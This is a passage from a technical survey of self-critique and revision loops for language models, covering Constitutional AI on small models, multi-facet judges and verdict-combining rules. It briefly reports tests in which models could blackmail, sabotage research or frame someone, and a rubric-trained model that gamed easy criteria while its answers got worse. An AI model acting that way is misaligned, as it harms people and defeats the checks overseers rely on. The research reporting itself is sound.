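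An acceptance rule makes the loop depend on a judge again. Bell and colleagues report that the model tended to flag violations in its own drafts that a stronger judge did not find, which leads to needless revisions. They also saw the opposite problem when they ran the loop on a model fine-tuned on earlier revisions. Quality could fall, possibly because the model's drafts named the principles and so passed the check without following them.

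Much of the same team later trained models to decide whether to keep or revise a draft (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*). Before this training, models prompted to make that choice revised between 21% and 99% of the time. Each model judged its own drafts, so differences between the drafts must explain some of that range, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. The training penalised a revision if an outside judge preferred the model's own draft, a comparison that neither of the two older loops makes. Even so, the trained models revised over 90% of their drafts on the test prompts, some of which were adversarial.

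### Attempts with small open models

The 2022 experiments used Anthropic's own models. In 2025 researchers tried the method on open models small enough to run cheaply, with mixed results.

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, put Llama 3-8B through both stages. The model revised its replies to about 11,000 harmful prompts, and Zhang fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the revised replies. In the second stage, Zhang replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate preference model. GPT-4o chose the better reply in each pair. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, and the average score on a test of general conversation fell by 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of that loss came in the second turn of the conversation.

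The trained model also tended to end its answers by repeating the same polite sentences. Zhang traced this to the revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis that the model had learned to imitate. Zhang concludes that self-improvement may emerge only in larger models, but one model is weak evidence for that. The more direct lesson is to filter the revisions before training on them, which nobody did here. A simple check for repetition might have been enough, and Zhang proposes having another model clean them up.

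Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, examined the critique step. They took four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, suppressed their tendency to refuse, and had each model critique and revise each of its replies to 90 harmful prompts once. The two Llama-based models improved the most. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 often failed to identify the harm, and some critiques even suggested ways to make a harmful reply more effective. Llama 3.1 often identified the harm, but its revisions added a warning and left the harmful content in.

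It is unclear how much of this reflects the models' design. Suppressing refusals damaged Qwen more than the Llama models, and Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell by 20 points, nearly to chance. Chacón Menke and Phan also found that listing the kinds of harm explicitly and telling the model to recommend a refusal only "if necessary" kept it from flagging and changing harmless replies.

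Bell and colleagues' newer trained approach did better than a replication of Constitutional AI on the same 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3. An AI judge preferred the newer model's replies in about 77% of comparisons on principles held back from training. This was a hard test for Constitutional AI, which trains a model on a fixed set of principles. The newer model also drafted, critiqued and revised each answer before giving it, while the Constitutional AI model answered directly.

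### Constitutions in 2026

Methods that use a constitution no longer always include critique and revision. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used no revision in *Open Character Training*, which gave three small models new personalities, such as sarcastic or caring, from constitutions of about ten first-person statements. A stronger model wrote replies with the constitution in its prompt, and the small model was trained to favor these over its own. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) still uses critique and revision. A model lists the changes needed under one principle, then rewrites the answer using only that critique, and the rewritten answers are used to fine-tune a Mistral model.

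In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its constitution's list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* that its training approach has "evolved significantly" since 2023, and that Claude now uses the constitution to write conversations and replies for training and to rank possible replies. Anthropic doesn't say there whether any of this still follows the 2022 procedure.

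*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's datasets, made up of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude first answers under instructions that encourage replies in line with the constitution. It then reviews the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit it better. The researchers tested the resulting models in invented situations where an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Models trained on the full dataset misbehaved about 1% of the time. Without the final rewrite, the rate was 19%, close to the 22% measured before any such training.

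That result is evidence against a general worry about over-editing. The drafts were already decent, and rewriting all of them still made more difference than any other step the researchers removed. But the rewriting model was far stronger than those of 2022, and it used the section that applied to the case instead of a random principle.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained on synthetic documents about the constitution, and for these they added the checks that the original loop lacked. They instruct Claude to copy a document unchanged if it is already good. Claude then scores each document for consistency with the constitution, and only those that score well go into the training data.

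## Scoring each facet and combining the verdicts

Judging a reply facet by facet takes extra judgements, which are worthwhile only if the facets are separate. Two facets are separate if a reply can pass either one while failing the other, and the judge can tell when this happens. Otherwise the critique can lead the model to make the wrong revision. If a judge marks a reply down for unrequested advice on both empathy and communication skill, the model may try to sound warmer when it only needed to drop the advice.

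### Warm replies with bad advice

Wang and colleagues published one case in which the facets work as intended. A woman complains that a friend who has known her since childhood still treats her like a little girl. A BlenderBot variant answers that it has had a friend like that, and adds, "you should feel as though you are a better person." The judge passes this reply on empathy and communication skill but fails it on coherence. That seems right, since the reply is friendly and doesn't scold, but its ending makes no sense.

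A warm reply with bad advice is harder to handle. Suppose someone asks what to do about their insomnia, and the model writes, "I'm so sorry, those nights sound miserable. A few glasses of wine before bed should help." The first sentence is enough for the reply to pass on empathy. The reply also passes on communication skill, because the person asked for advice, and on coherence, because it answers the question. The three facets cover whether advice is welcome and relevant, but not whether it is good. No acceptance rule can fix this, because every facet passes.

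If the person hadn't asked for advice, the same reply would fail on communication skill, but for the wrong reason. The critique would be that the reply gave advice without permission, and the model could fix that by asking whether the person would like a suggestion and then recommending the wine.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics (lists of criteria for a judge), treats this kind of gap as inherent in the method, because a judge with a list of things to check has reason to ignore everything else. A fourth facet for sound advice would close this gap, but the survey warns that each added criterion creates new ways for criteria to interfere with one another.

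### Theory, general lists and checklists

Wang and colleagues took empathy and communication skill from established theories of support. A theory provides a reason for each facet and sometimes labelled data. But its rules can come from a setting that doesn't quite match, as with advice on a website where people post questions.

A general list applies the same criteria to every kind of reply. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), for example, had judges rate completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Because the list never changes, a designer can measure the judge's accuracy on each facet and set thresholds from data. But the critiques tend to be general too, such as "incomplete" with no mention of what is missing.

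A checklist written for each request is more specific. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) recommends that each item be objective, so that a program or model can check it, and atomic, meaning it covers a single aspect of quality. The paper compares two ways of getting a language model to write the list. Showing the model only the request produced more natural items, but also showing it candidate replies produced more objective and more atomic items.

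RefineBench showed that such checklists help a model find its mistakes. Lee and colleagues noticed that without the list, reasoning models kept fixing aspects they had already addressed. But *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists don't always improve an AI judge's evaluations. Even the unhelpful items often resembled ones people wrote.

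Nobody can measure a judge's accuracy on an item that appears only once. Long lists also make the all-must-pass rule very strict. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied the whole RefineBench checklist on 29.5% of its first answers, a rate that a model would reach on ten independent items by passing each one 88.5% of the time.

For emotional support, a short fixed list plus one or two items specific to the conversation seems a reasonable compromise. For the person whose fiancé had left, an extra item could be that the reply must not send them to their family.

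Some facets are also easier to judge than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found fairly high agreement between judges on visible features, such as whether a reply refuses a violent request, and weak agreement on cultural sensitivity. Empathy is probably closer to cultural sensitivity in this respect.

### How well judges keep criteria apart

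The clearest test is to damage a text in one respect and see which scores fall. Hu, Gao and colleagues did this in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), using 1,000 short texts, including summaries, and 18 kinds of damage. They had GPT-3.5 score each text on one criterion at a time, before and after the damage. The table gives the average fall in score for three kinds of damage.

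| Change to the text | Coherence | Grammar | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1.16 | 3.65 | 1.22 |
| A fact that conflicts with the source | 2.91 | 2.78 | 3.68 |

The coherence score hardly changed when the sentences were out of order, though it should have fallen. It fell by almost three points when the text contradicted its source, even though coherence was defined only by how the text reads. The grammar score fell nearly as far when the text contradicted its source, which has no bearing on grammar.

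GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting the intended damage but worse at keeping the other scores unchanged. Telling the models to consider only the given criterion improved results only slightly and inconsistently. GPT-3.5 and the GPT-4 of that time are long out of date, but studies from 2026 still find that criteria affect one another.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared judging each criterion in a separate call with judging them all in one call. On medical conversations, the open model Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 89% of criteria, but all the verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. On a set with only three fixed criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, the two methods gave the same score 70% of the time, and all three scores matched for 41% of replies. Repeated runs of the same evaluation agreed at least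 98% of the time, so random variation doesn't explain these differences.

The 36% is less alarming than it sounds, because the lists had up to ten criteria, and ten independent verdicts that each match 89% of the time would all match in about 31% of cases. Still, under the all-must-pass rule, one changed verdict can change the decision.

Sub-scores can also correlate for good reasons, since a skilled writer tends to do well on everything. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, therefore measured the correlation that remained between sub-scores after a statistical model accounted for essay quality. This remainder estimates halo, the tendency of a general impression to influence each score. Among six cheaper judges, scoring each dimension in its own call cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16. In a further check, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of two trained human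 raters, though Sunkavalli considers the comparison with humans unresolved.

Separate calls are therefore a sensible default, and the three-facet judge already uses them. But they don't fully prevent confusion, since Hu and colleagues found it even with one criterion per prompt.

A judge's verdict should change when the quality being judged changes, as well as stay the same under irrelevant changes. A judge that passed everything would meet the second requirement perfectly but fail the first. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this problem. Its judges scored 0.945 for staying steady under irrelevant changes but only 0.319 for responding to a change in the quality they were judging.

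A designer can test for both problems by damaging one facet of a good reply at a time and checking that only that facet's verdict changes. The published accuracies of the three-facet judge can't show this, because each test example has a label for only one facet.

### Rules for combining verdicts

Some judges score each facet, and the acceptance rule then needs thresholds. Let s_k be the score on facet k, from 0 to 1, and τ_k the lowest passing score. The verdict v_k is 1 if s_k ≥ τ_k and 0 otherwise. The weights w_k add up to 1, and τ is a threshold for the weighted total.

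In the care-home example, the draft was sympathetic and relevant but gave unrequested advice. Suppose it scores 0.9 on empathy, 0.3 on communication skill and 0.9 on coherence. With equal weights, a passing score of 0.5 on each facet and a total threshold of 0.6, the rules give different decisions:

| Rule | Accept the reply if | Decision on the draft |
|---|---|---|
| All must pass | v_1 × v_2 × … × v_K = 1 | Revise |
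| One failure allowed | v_1 + v_2 + … + v_K ≥ K − 1 | Accept |
| Weighted sum | w_1 s_1 + … + w_K s_K ≥ τ | Accept (the sum is 0.70) |
| Weighted sum with essential facets | Every essential facet passes and the sum is at least τ | Revise if communication skill is essential |

Separate thresholds let a designer be stricter on some facets than on others while still requiring every facet to pass. A judge that outputs only pass or fail has its thresholds built in through its instructions or training labels.

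Thresholds don't carry over well from one judge to another. Twelve judges in Sunkavalli's study scored the same 977 essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores were similar, from 0.47 to 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points. At a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheaper judges wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. Correcting its average against 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed 16%. One update within the same model family lowered scores by 133 points, so even a new version of the same judge needs new thresholds.

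A weighted sum lets a high score on one facet make up for a low score on another. This is useful when the facets trade off, but the weights are hard to choose. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that with equal weights, several minor criteria can outweigh an essential one, and overlapping criteria reward the same property twice.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) explains that equal weights may not give criteria equal influence. If empathy scores run from 0.1 to 0.9 and coherence scores only from 0.4 to 0.6, a change from worst to best on empathy moves the total four times as far as the same change on coherence.

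*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adds that a flat sum ignores dependencies between criteria, so a reply could earn credit for clearly explaining a wrong recommendation. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) limits such trade-offs by setting the sum to zero if any essential criterion fails, or if two or more are only partly met.

A designer could instead have the judge combine the facets and give an overall verdict. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, the judges' overall scores followed their style scores almost perfectly, while conciseness counted for little. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges' scores on the criteria explained between 10% and 74% of the variation in their overall verdicts. Combining the verdicts in code at least makes the rule visible.

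The strongest evidence against a plain sum comes from a training experiment. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions, with a weighted sum of rubric verdicts as the reward. The model's rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

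The model had learned to satisfy easy criteria. The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see how different changes affected the reward. Merely naming a relevant item raised it by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

They then changed how the criteria were combined and trained again. With the wording of the criteria unchanged, requiring each group to pass together gave a score of 34.9 on the physicians' criteria. With a rewritten rubric, requiring everything to pass as one unit gave 36.9, and partial credit for each group gave 36.3. One overall score for the original list gave 36.7. All of these beat the plain sum but remained far below the untrained model. These results are a reason not to score criteria singly and add them up, but they don't favour all-must-pass over partial credit or one overall score. A loop with two revisions,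 though, puts far less pressure on the judge than 300 steps of training.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) held the criteria and verdicts fixed and found that changing how the verdicts were combined added little. Neither new weights nor a hierarchy of criteria brought consistent gains. The two results are compatible, because changing the weights still lets high scores on some criteria make up for low scores on others.

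### The case for rejecting on one failure

The argument for the all-must-pass rule in a revision loop has four premises:

1. Every facet covers a fault that can make a reply harmful.
2. Strengths elsewhere in the reply don't make up for that fault.
3. When the judge reports a fault, it is usually there.
4. Revising a good reply by mistake does less damage than sending a bad one.

If all four hold, one failed facet is reason enough to revise.

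A reply that is incoherent or blames the person for their problems can plausibly do harm. Some of the other faults are less clearly harmful. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples of an unhelpful reply, a person says they feel worthless and asks how to change that. The supporter tells them to watch out for the feeling because "it can be a sign of worsening depression". This counts as a failure of communication skill, but it could still be worth saying even though it may not be comforting.

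The claim that strength on one facet never compensates for failure on another is the weakest of the four. A reply to someone who describes taking an overdose should say "Call an ambulance now", but that is an order, and orders fail on communication skill. Taken literally, the rule would send the reply back for revision because of its most important sentence. In milder cases, a person might forgive some unrequested advice from a supporter who has clearly understood them.

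A designer can address this by writing exceptions into the facets, as Wang and colleagues did for advice the user asked for. They also let a reply pass the empathy facet if it shows any one of the three forms of empathy, but nothing makes up for a failure on another facet. The strictness of the rule therefore depends on how the facets are divided. Someone who made each form of empathy its own facet would reject many more replies.

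Whether the judge is usually right depends on the judge and the number of facets. The relative cost of mistakes can go into a simple formula. Let p be the probability that a reply is bad, B the cost of sending a bad reply and R the cost of revising a good one. If revision fixes bad replies, then revising is the better choice when

p × B > (1 − p) × R, or p > R / (R + B).

If sending a bad reply does nine times as much harm as a needless revision, the loop should revise whenever the chance of a bad reply is above 10%. A strict rule then makes sense even if many of its rejections are mistaken, but less so if revisions often damage good replies.

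### How often all three facets pass

GPT-3.5's first drafts passed on empathy 92.20% of the time, on communication skill 84.02% and on coherence 91.28%. If the facets were independent, the share passing all three would be

0.9220 × 0.8402 × 0.9128 ≈ 0.707, or 70.7%.

Based on the three failure rates alone (7.80%, 15.98% and 8.72%), the share of drafts that pass on all three facets could be anywhere from 67.5% to 84.0%. It is 67.5% if no draft fails on more than one facet, because the share that fails is then the sum of the three rates, 32.5%. It is 84.0% if every draft that fails on empathy or coherence also fails on communication skill.

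The actual figure was 75.57%, about five points higher than if the facets were independent, so failures tend to occur together. The actual figure was also higher for all five dialogue models that Wang and colleagues tested before training, by 3.7 to 7.9 points.

Some conversations are harder than others, which would produce this pattern even with a perfect judge. The overlap between empathy and communication skill could also produce it, as could a halo effect in the judge. The pass rates can't separate these causes.

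Between 67% and 83% of the rejected drafts failed on just one facet. For every 100 drafts, there were 32.5 failed verdicts spread over 24.43 rejected drafts. Each rejected draft had at least one failure, so the other 8.07 were second or third failures. If no draft failed on all three facets, 8.07 drafts failed on exactly two, which gives the 67%. If every draft with several failures failed on all three, there were only 4.04 of them, which gives the 83%.

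The choice of rule matters because allowing one failure would have accepted 92% to 96% of the first drafts, and most of the revisions would never have happened.

### How false alarms add up

A false alarm is a failed verdict on a facet where the reply is sound. If each facet has a false-alarm rate of α and the errors are independent, the all-must-pass rule rejects a sound reply with probability

1 − (1 − α)^K.

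If each facet's verdict has a 5% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 14% for three facets and 40% for ten. If the errors tend to coincide, the chance is lower, but it can't fall below 5%. If they never coincide, it rises to 15% for three facets and 50% for ten.

The effect on the revision queue is larger still. Suppose that 80% of drafts are sound and the loop catches 90% of the bad ones. With three facets, 39% of the rejected drafts would be sound. With ten facets, 64% would be, so most revisions would be attempts to fix sound replies.

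A needless rejection rate of 5% per facet is realistic for the three-facet judge. An annotator disagreed with it on 24 of 200 replies, and the judge was stricter in most of those cases. It therefore needlessly rejected roughly 7% to 12% of all replies, close to what three facets at 5% each would produce.

Many judges make more mistakes than that. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several judges' verdicts with human labels on pass-or-fail criteria for medical replies, and accuracy ranged from 70% to 80%. If each verdict had an 80% chance of being correct and errors were independent, three verdicts would all be correct 51% of the time, and ten would all be correct 11% of the time.

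Judging each facet more leniently reduces false alarms, but the judge also misses more real faults. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the rate for each facet has to be 1.7% with three facets and 0.5% with ten.

A designer could also reject a reply only when two judges both find fault with it. If each judge had a 5% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, the combined rate would be 0.25%. But Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges tend to make the same mistakes. When Jev, an inexpensive classifier, was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. A second AI judge is therefore a much weaker check than the 0.25% figure suggests.

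### ProMiSe: different rules for stopping and replacing

The three-facet loop uses its acceptance rule only to decide when to stop. *Self-Refinement of Language Models from External Proxy Metrics Feedback* (Ramji, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents ProMiSe, a method that also checks whether a revision is better than the reply it replaces. The paper applies ProMiSe to questions about a document, where a good answer should be specific, faithful to the document and relevant to the conversation.

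The scores come from automatic metrics instead of a prompted judge. Three metrics measure word overlap, two of them with the document and one with the conversation. A fourth, WeCheck, is a trained model that estimates whether the document supports the answer. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The model writes several drafts. Each metric votes for the draft it scores highest, and the draft with the most votes wins.
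2. If the winner reaches the threshold on every metric, the program returns it.
3. Otherwise, the model writes one revision for each principle. Each prompt contains three worked examples of an answer improving on that principle.
4. The metrics vote again to choose one of the revisions.
5. If the chosen revision reaches every threshold, the program returns it.
6. If it doesn't, the program compares it with the current answer, keeps the better one by a weighted test, and starts another round from step 3.

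For the weighted test, let m_t(y) be the score of answer y on metric t. The revision y′ replaces the current answer y if

Σ_t w_t · 1[m_t(y′) ≥ m_t(y)] > λ,

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, w_t is the metric's weight and λ is a threshold chosen by the user. The test counts which metrics held steady or improved and ignores the size of each change. A revision could therefore replace the current answer after tiny gains on two metrics and a large loss on a third.

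Ramji and colleagues tested two now-obsolete models, FLAN-T5-XXL and Llama 2 13B, on the datasets MultiDoc2Dial and QuAC. The thresholds were low, at 0.02 and 0.05 for word overlap and 0.5 for WeCheck, so most answers passed on the first try. With FLAN-T5 and all four metrics, refinement changed about 20% of the sampled answers on MultiDoc2Dial and 22% on QuAC.

The table shows how many points the average score changed between the winning first draft and the final answer when the algorithm used all four metrics.

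| Final measure | MultiDoc2Dial, FLAN-T5 | MultiDoc2Dial, Llama 2 | QuAC, FLAN-T5 | QuAC, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the reference answer (ROUGE-L) | +0.08 | −0.30 | −2.35 | −2.09 |
| Reference words recovered (recall) | +1.90 | +1.41 | +0.43 | +1.10 |
| Reference meaning recovered (BERTScore recall) | +1.16 | +0.47 | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| Answer words found in the document (K-precision) | +1.57 | +0.59 | +0.51 | +0.07 |
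| Answer meaning found in the document (BERTScore K-precision) | +2.05 | +0.78 | +2.47 | +1.46 |

Most measures rose, but ROUGE-L fell in three of the four cases. Across all the combinations of metrics tested, it fell in nine of twelve cases. When WeCheck was the only metric, both recall measures also fell on QuAC.

Ramji and colleagues attribute the fall in ROUGE-L to length. On QuAC, FLAN-T5's answers grew from about 18 to 21 words, while the reference answers averaged under 13. Longer answers can recover more of the reference, so length may also explain some of the gains in recall. The gains on the document measures are less surprising, because the algorithm selects answers partly for their overlap with the document.

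A further analysis supports requiring answers to improve on several metrics. In a run that used only the three word-overlap metrics, BERTScore recall rose by an average of 8.3% for answers that improved on all three, but fell by 1.7% for those that improved on only one.

GPT-4 preferred the refined answers in every MultiDoc2Dial comparison, but results on QuAC were weaker when WeCheck was the only metric. Ramji and colleagues acknowledge the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

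The refined answers were also useful for training. FLAN-T5 generated 10,000 short dialogues with refinement and another set without it, and Ramji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on each. Training on the unrefined dialogues lowered recall from 38.6 to 33.8 and left K-precision near 77, while training on the refined ones raised recall to 40.6 and K-precision to 84.5. When they added the refined dialogues to 38,000 human-annotated examples, the gain was under one point on every measure.

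## Revising a reply on the facets that failed

When a draft fails, the program has to give the revising model some feedback. Suppose someone writes that their dog of fourteen years died yesterday, and the model drafts, "It must hurt so much to lose your cat after all those years. Grief often lasts for several months." The judge fails this draft on coherence. The program could report only that the draft failed, or it could also name the facet, which narrows the search for the error. It could also supply a written critique ("The person lost a dog, not a cat") or mark the faulty words.

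Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the names of the failed facets and left it to find the fault itself. Their judge is a classifier that outputs a label without a reason, so a written critique would have required another model.

### How much detail helps

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.3% on RefineBench when it worked alone and 94.7% when the prompt listed the failed items. When Lee and colleagues showed it the whole checklist without marking the failed items, it scored 75.8%. Llama 3.1 70B scored 4.6% alone, 48.2% with the checklist and 69.7% with the failed items. For both models, roughly two thirds of the improvement came from the checklist alone. A support prompt could do the same simply by defining the three facets.

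When the prompt listed only half of the checklist items, the models fixed those accurately but still struggled with the rest. A fault that the judge misses will therefore probably remain, even if the model rewrites the reply for another reason.

More detailed feedback doesn't always improve the revision. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) used a checker that never makes mistakes on planning problems and puzzles such as graph colouring. The feedback ranged from a bare rejection to a list of every error, but the results hardly differed. A likely reason is that a puzzle's rules are already in the prompt, while a RefineBench checklist contains requirements the model may have missed. Support replies seem closer to RefineBench, because "show empathy" doesn't specify what a reply must do.

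Some models can't correct a reply even when the feedback is complete and correct. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, asked 19 models for short texts with exact requirements, such as a word count or certain words in certain places. A program reported every violation, and a text succeeded only if it met all the requirements within eight revisions. The average success rate ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences in the first drafts don't explain the gaps between models. Given the same drafts, all written by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 84.6% of the length tasks and Qwen3 14B on 15.8%.

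In most failed runs, the model at some point returned an exact copy of an earlier draft. Old drafts and feedback are kept in the prompt to prevent repeated mistakes. Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of removing them in runs where Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B were repeating themselves, leaving only the task, the current draft and its feedback. The models became 42 and 49 percentage points more likely, respectively, to write something new next, but their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points. With some other models and tasks, deleting the history made repetition worse.

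The best current models can follow precise instructions for revision. But a word count is much easier to specify than a comforting tone, and this experiment didn't rely on a judge that could make mistakes.

### How one repair damages another facet

Changing "cat" to "dog" would make the reply about the cat coherent without making it less empathetic. Deleting the first sentence would be the quickest way to make it coherent, but would leave only a fact about grief, which fails on empathy. The three-facet loop judges every facet again after each revision, so it would probably catch that failure, but only after using up a round.

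The published pass rates don't show how often GPT-3.5 introduced a new fault while fixing another. All three rates rose with each revision, but they are net figures. Coherence failures fell from 8.72% to 6.19% after the first revision, and some of that 6.19% may be new faults.

Yun, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ReFeed*, measured the damage directly in summaries, using three facets:

- Faithfulness is the share of the summary's sentences that are factually correct.
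- Completeness is the share of the document's key facts that appear in the summary.
- Conciseness is the share of the summary's sentences that contain a key fact.

The judge's feedback listed the inaccurate sentences, the missing facts and the sentences without a key fact. In the main comparison, Llama 3.1 8B both judged and revised the summaries, and GPT-4o scored the results. The summaries came from nine systems and covered nine domains.

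| Revision method | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 46.4 | 76.4 | 66.9 |
| Faithfulness only | 80.7 | 45.9 | 80.4 | 69.0 |
| Completeness only | 80.4 | 62.0 | 79.0 | 73.8 |
| Conciseness only | 76.7 | 44.2 | 86.3 | 69.1 |
| One facet at a time, new session for each | 78.4 | 51.5 | 84.8 | 71.6 |
| One facet at a time, same session | 78.9 | 53.2 | 80.0 | 70.7 |
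| All facets in one prompt | 80.1 | 56.0 | 83.6 | 73.2 |
| ReFeed (trained, all facets in one prompt) | 82.7 | 60.0 | 83.4 | 75.3 |

Revising for conciseness alone lowered completeness by 2.2 points and faithfulness by 1.3, though only the drop in completeness was statistically significant. Deleting sentences raises the conciseness score but can also remove key facts.

Revising for completeness alone, however, improved all three facets, and its average of 73.8 was higher than any untrained method covering all three achieved. Completeness had the most room to improve, and adding a missing fact seems to do less harm than cutting a sentence.

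### One facet at a time or all at once

Putting all the feedback in one prompt gave an average of 73.2, compared with 71.6 and 70.7 for the two methods that took one facet at a time. But those two methods always fixed conciseness last, and fixing conciseness did more damage than fixing any other facet, so the order may have lowered their averages.

Yun and colleagues then varied the order of the facets, using feedback from the larger Llama 3.1 70B. With a separate session for each facet, the completeness score was 63.2 when completeness came last and 55.3 when conciseness did. With all the feedback in one prompt, reordering the facets changed the completeness score by only 1.5 points.

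Revising on all three facets in one prompt scored between 75.5 and 76.7 on average across the facets, depending on the order of the feedback. Revising on one facet at a time, in separate sessions, averaged 73.3 with conciseness last and 76.1 with completeness last, so in the right order it does about as well as one prompt. But people may not know the right order in advance. One prompt is the better default because it is less sensitive to order and needs one revision instead of three.

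ProMiSe also revised the reply separately for each principle, but it generated these revisions in parallel and kept the best one, so one revision couldn't undo another's repair within the same round.

### When the feedback is wrong

Some of the damage comes from the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly lists a useful sentence as unnecessary, a model that follows the feedback deletes it. When Yun and colleagues replaced the 8B judge with the 70B one, revising for conciseness alone lowered completeness by 0.9 points instead of 2.2, and faithfulness rose slightly.

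They therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B to question the feedback. First, a larger model, QwQ-32B-preview, wrote out its reasoning as it revised thousands of summaries. The researchers instructed it to consider all the facets together, to go back if one fix harmed another, and to check whether the feedback was right. They also showed it the best of 13 summaries of the same document as a target. They kept an example only if the revision had no factual errors, scored at least 0.5 on the other two facets and improved on all three. This left about 7,700 examples for training the smaller model, with the facets in random order.

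The result, ReFeed, averaged 75.3, and the order of the feedback changed its completeness score by only 0.5 points. Three postgraduate students also checked summaries of a sample of the documents. Based on their judgements, ReFeed averaged 76.7, a single prompt with all the feedback and no training averaged 72.5, and the two methods that handled one facet at a time averaged about 69.

It is less certain that questioning the feedback caused the gain. Yun and colleagues also trained a model on ordinary reasoning that accepted the feedback as given, and that model did slightly worse than the untrained one. But its training data also didn't use the best summaries as targets, so either difference could explain the gain.

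A better judge helped more than a more sceptical reviser. The untrained model, given all the feedback in one prompt, averaged 76.0 with the 70B judge, while ReFeed averaged 75.3 with the 8B judge. But worse feedback lowered ReFeed's average by only 1.7 points, compared with 2.8 for the untrained model.

Scepticism about feedback is also less useful in a loop with an acceptance rule. ReFeed revises a summary once and stops, but the three-facet loop sends the revised reply back to the same judge. If the model has rightly ignored a false verdict, the judge may well fail the reply again for the same reason.

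### Separate judgements and joint revision

Nathani, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied separate feedback to reasoning problems in *MAF* (multi-aspect feedback). Each feedback module checks for one type of error, such as a missing step, a redundant step or a mistake about everyday facts. Most modules are prompted language models, but a Python interpreter checks program syntax.

The researchers had found that when a single prompt listed every error type, the feedback was good for the first few types and much worse for the rest. They say this is because the model has to look for many things at once and the prompt gets longer with each type.

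MAF, by Nathani and colleagues, revises immediately after feedback on syntax or variable names, but collects the other modules' feedback and revises once for all of it. Applying all the feedback at once could stop a program from running. For example, if one module suggests renaming the variable x to apples while another reports a problem in the line that calculates x, the model may rename x in some places and not in others.

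The experiments date from 2023 and used two long-obsolete OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and the original ChatGPT model, on four datasets. MAF beat Self-Refine, which uses one general critique, in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, but it beat the unrevised answers in only five. With ChatGPT, MAF raised accuracy on maths problems containing irrelevant details from 72.0% to 77.8%, while Self-Refine raised it to 76.0%. On DROP, a test of reasoning about passages of text, MAF lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.9%, and Self-Refine lowered it to 45.5%.

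Much of the loss on DROP came from revising answers that were already right. MAF scored 72.7% when a checker with access to the correct answers stopped the revisions once an answer was right. Real systems have no such checker, but the result supports using an acceptance rule that leaves good drafts unchanged.

A smaller test on 100 maths problems compared the two kinds of timing. ChatGPT solved 73 without revision, 69 with all feedback postponed, 73 with all of it applied immediately, and 78 with a mixture of the two. With the other model, all three versions did worse than no revision. A hundred problems are too few to conclude much from differences this small.

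The results of MAF and ReFeed both fit a loop that judges each facet separately and then makes one joint revision, as the three-facet loop does. MAF seems to favour separating facets and ReFeed combining them because the two results concern different steps. MAF separates the search for faults, then mostly revises for all of them at once. ReFeed used one judging task for faithfulness and another for the other two facets, then combined the feedback. The exception to joint revision is a repair that changes what the other critiques refer to, which should come first.

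### The missing control

None of this shows that the feedback improved GPT-3.5's support replies. Wang and colleagues compared the revised replies with the first drafts, so any improvement could have come from the extra tries. Two further comparisons would separate the effect of the feedback from that of the extra tries. In one, GPT-3.5 would write a fresh draft whenever the first one failed, without seeing the failed reply. In the other, it would see the failed reply and be asked to improve it, without being told which facets had failed. Bai and colleagues ran a test like the second for Constitutional AI and found that large models revised about as well without a critique.

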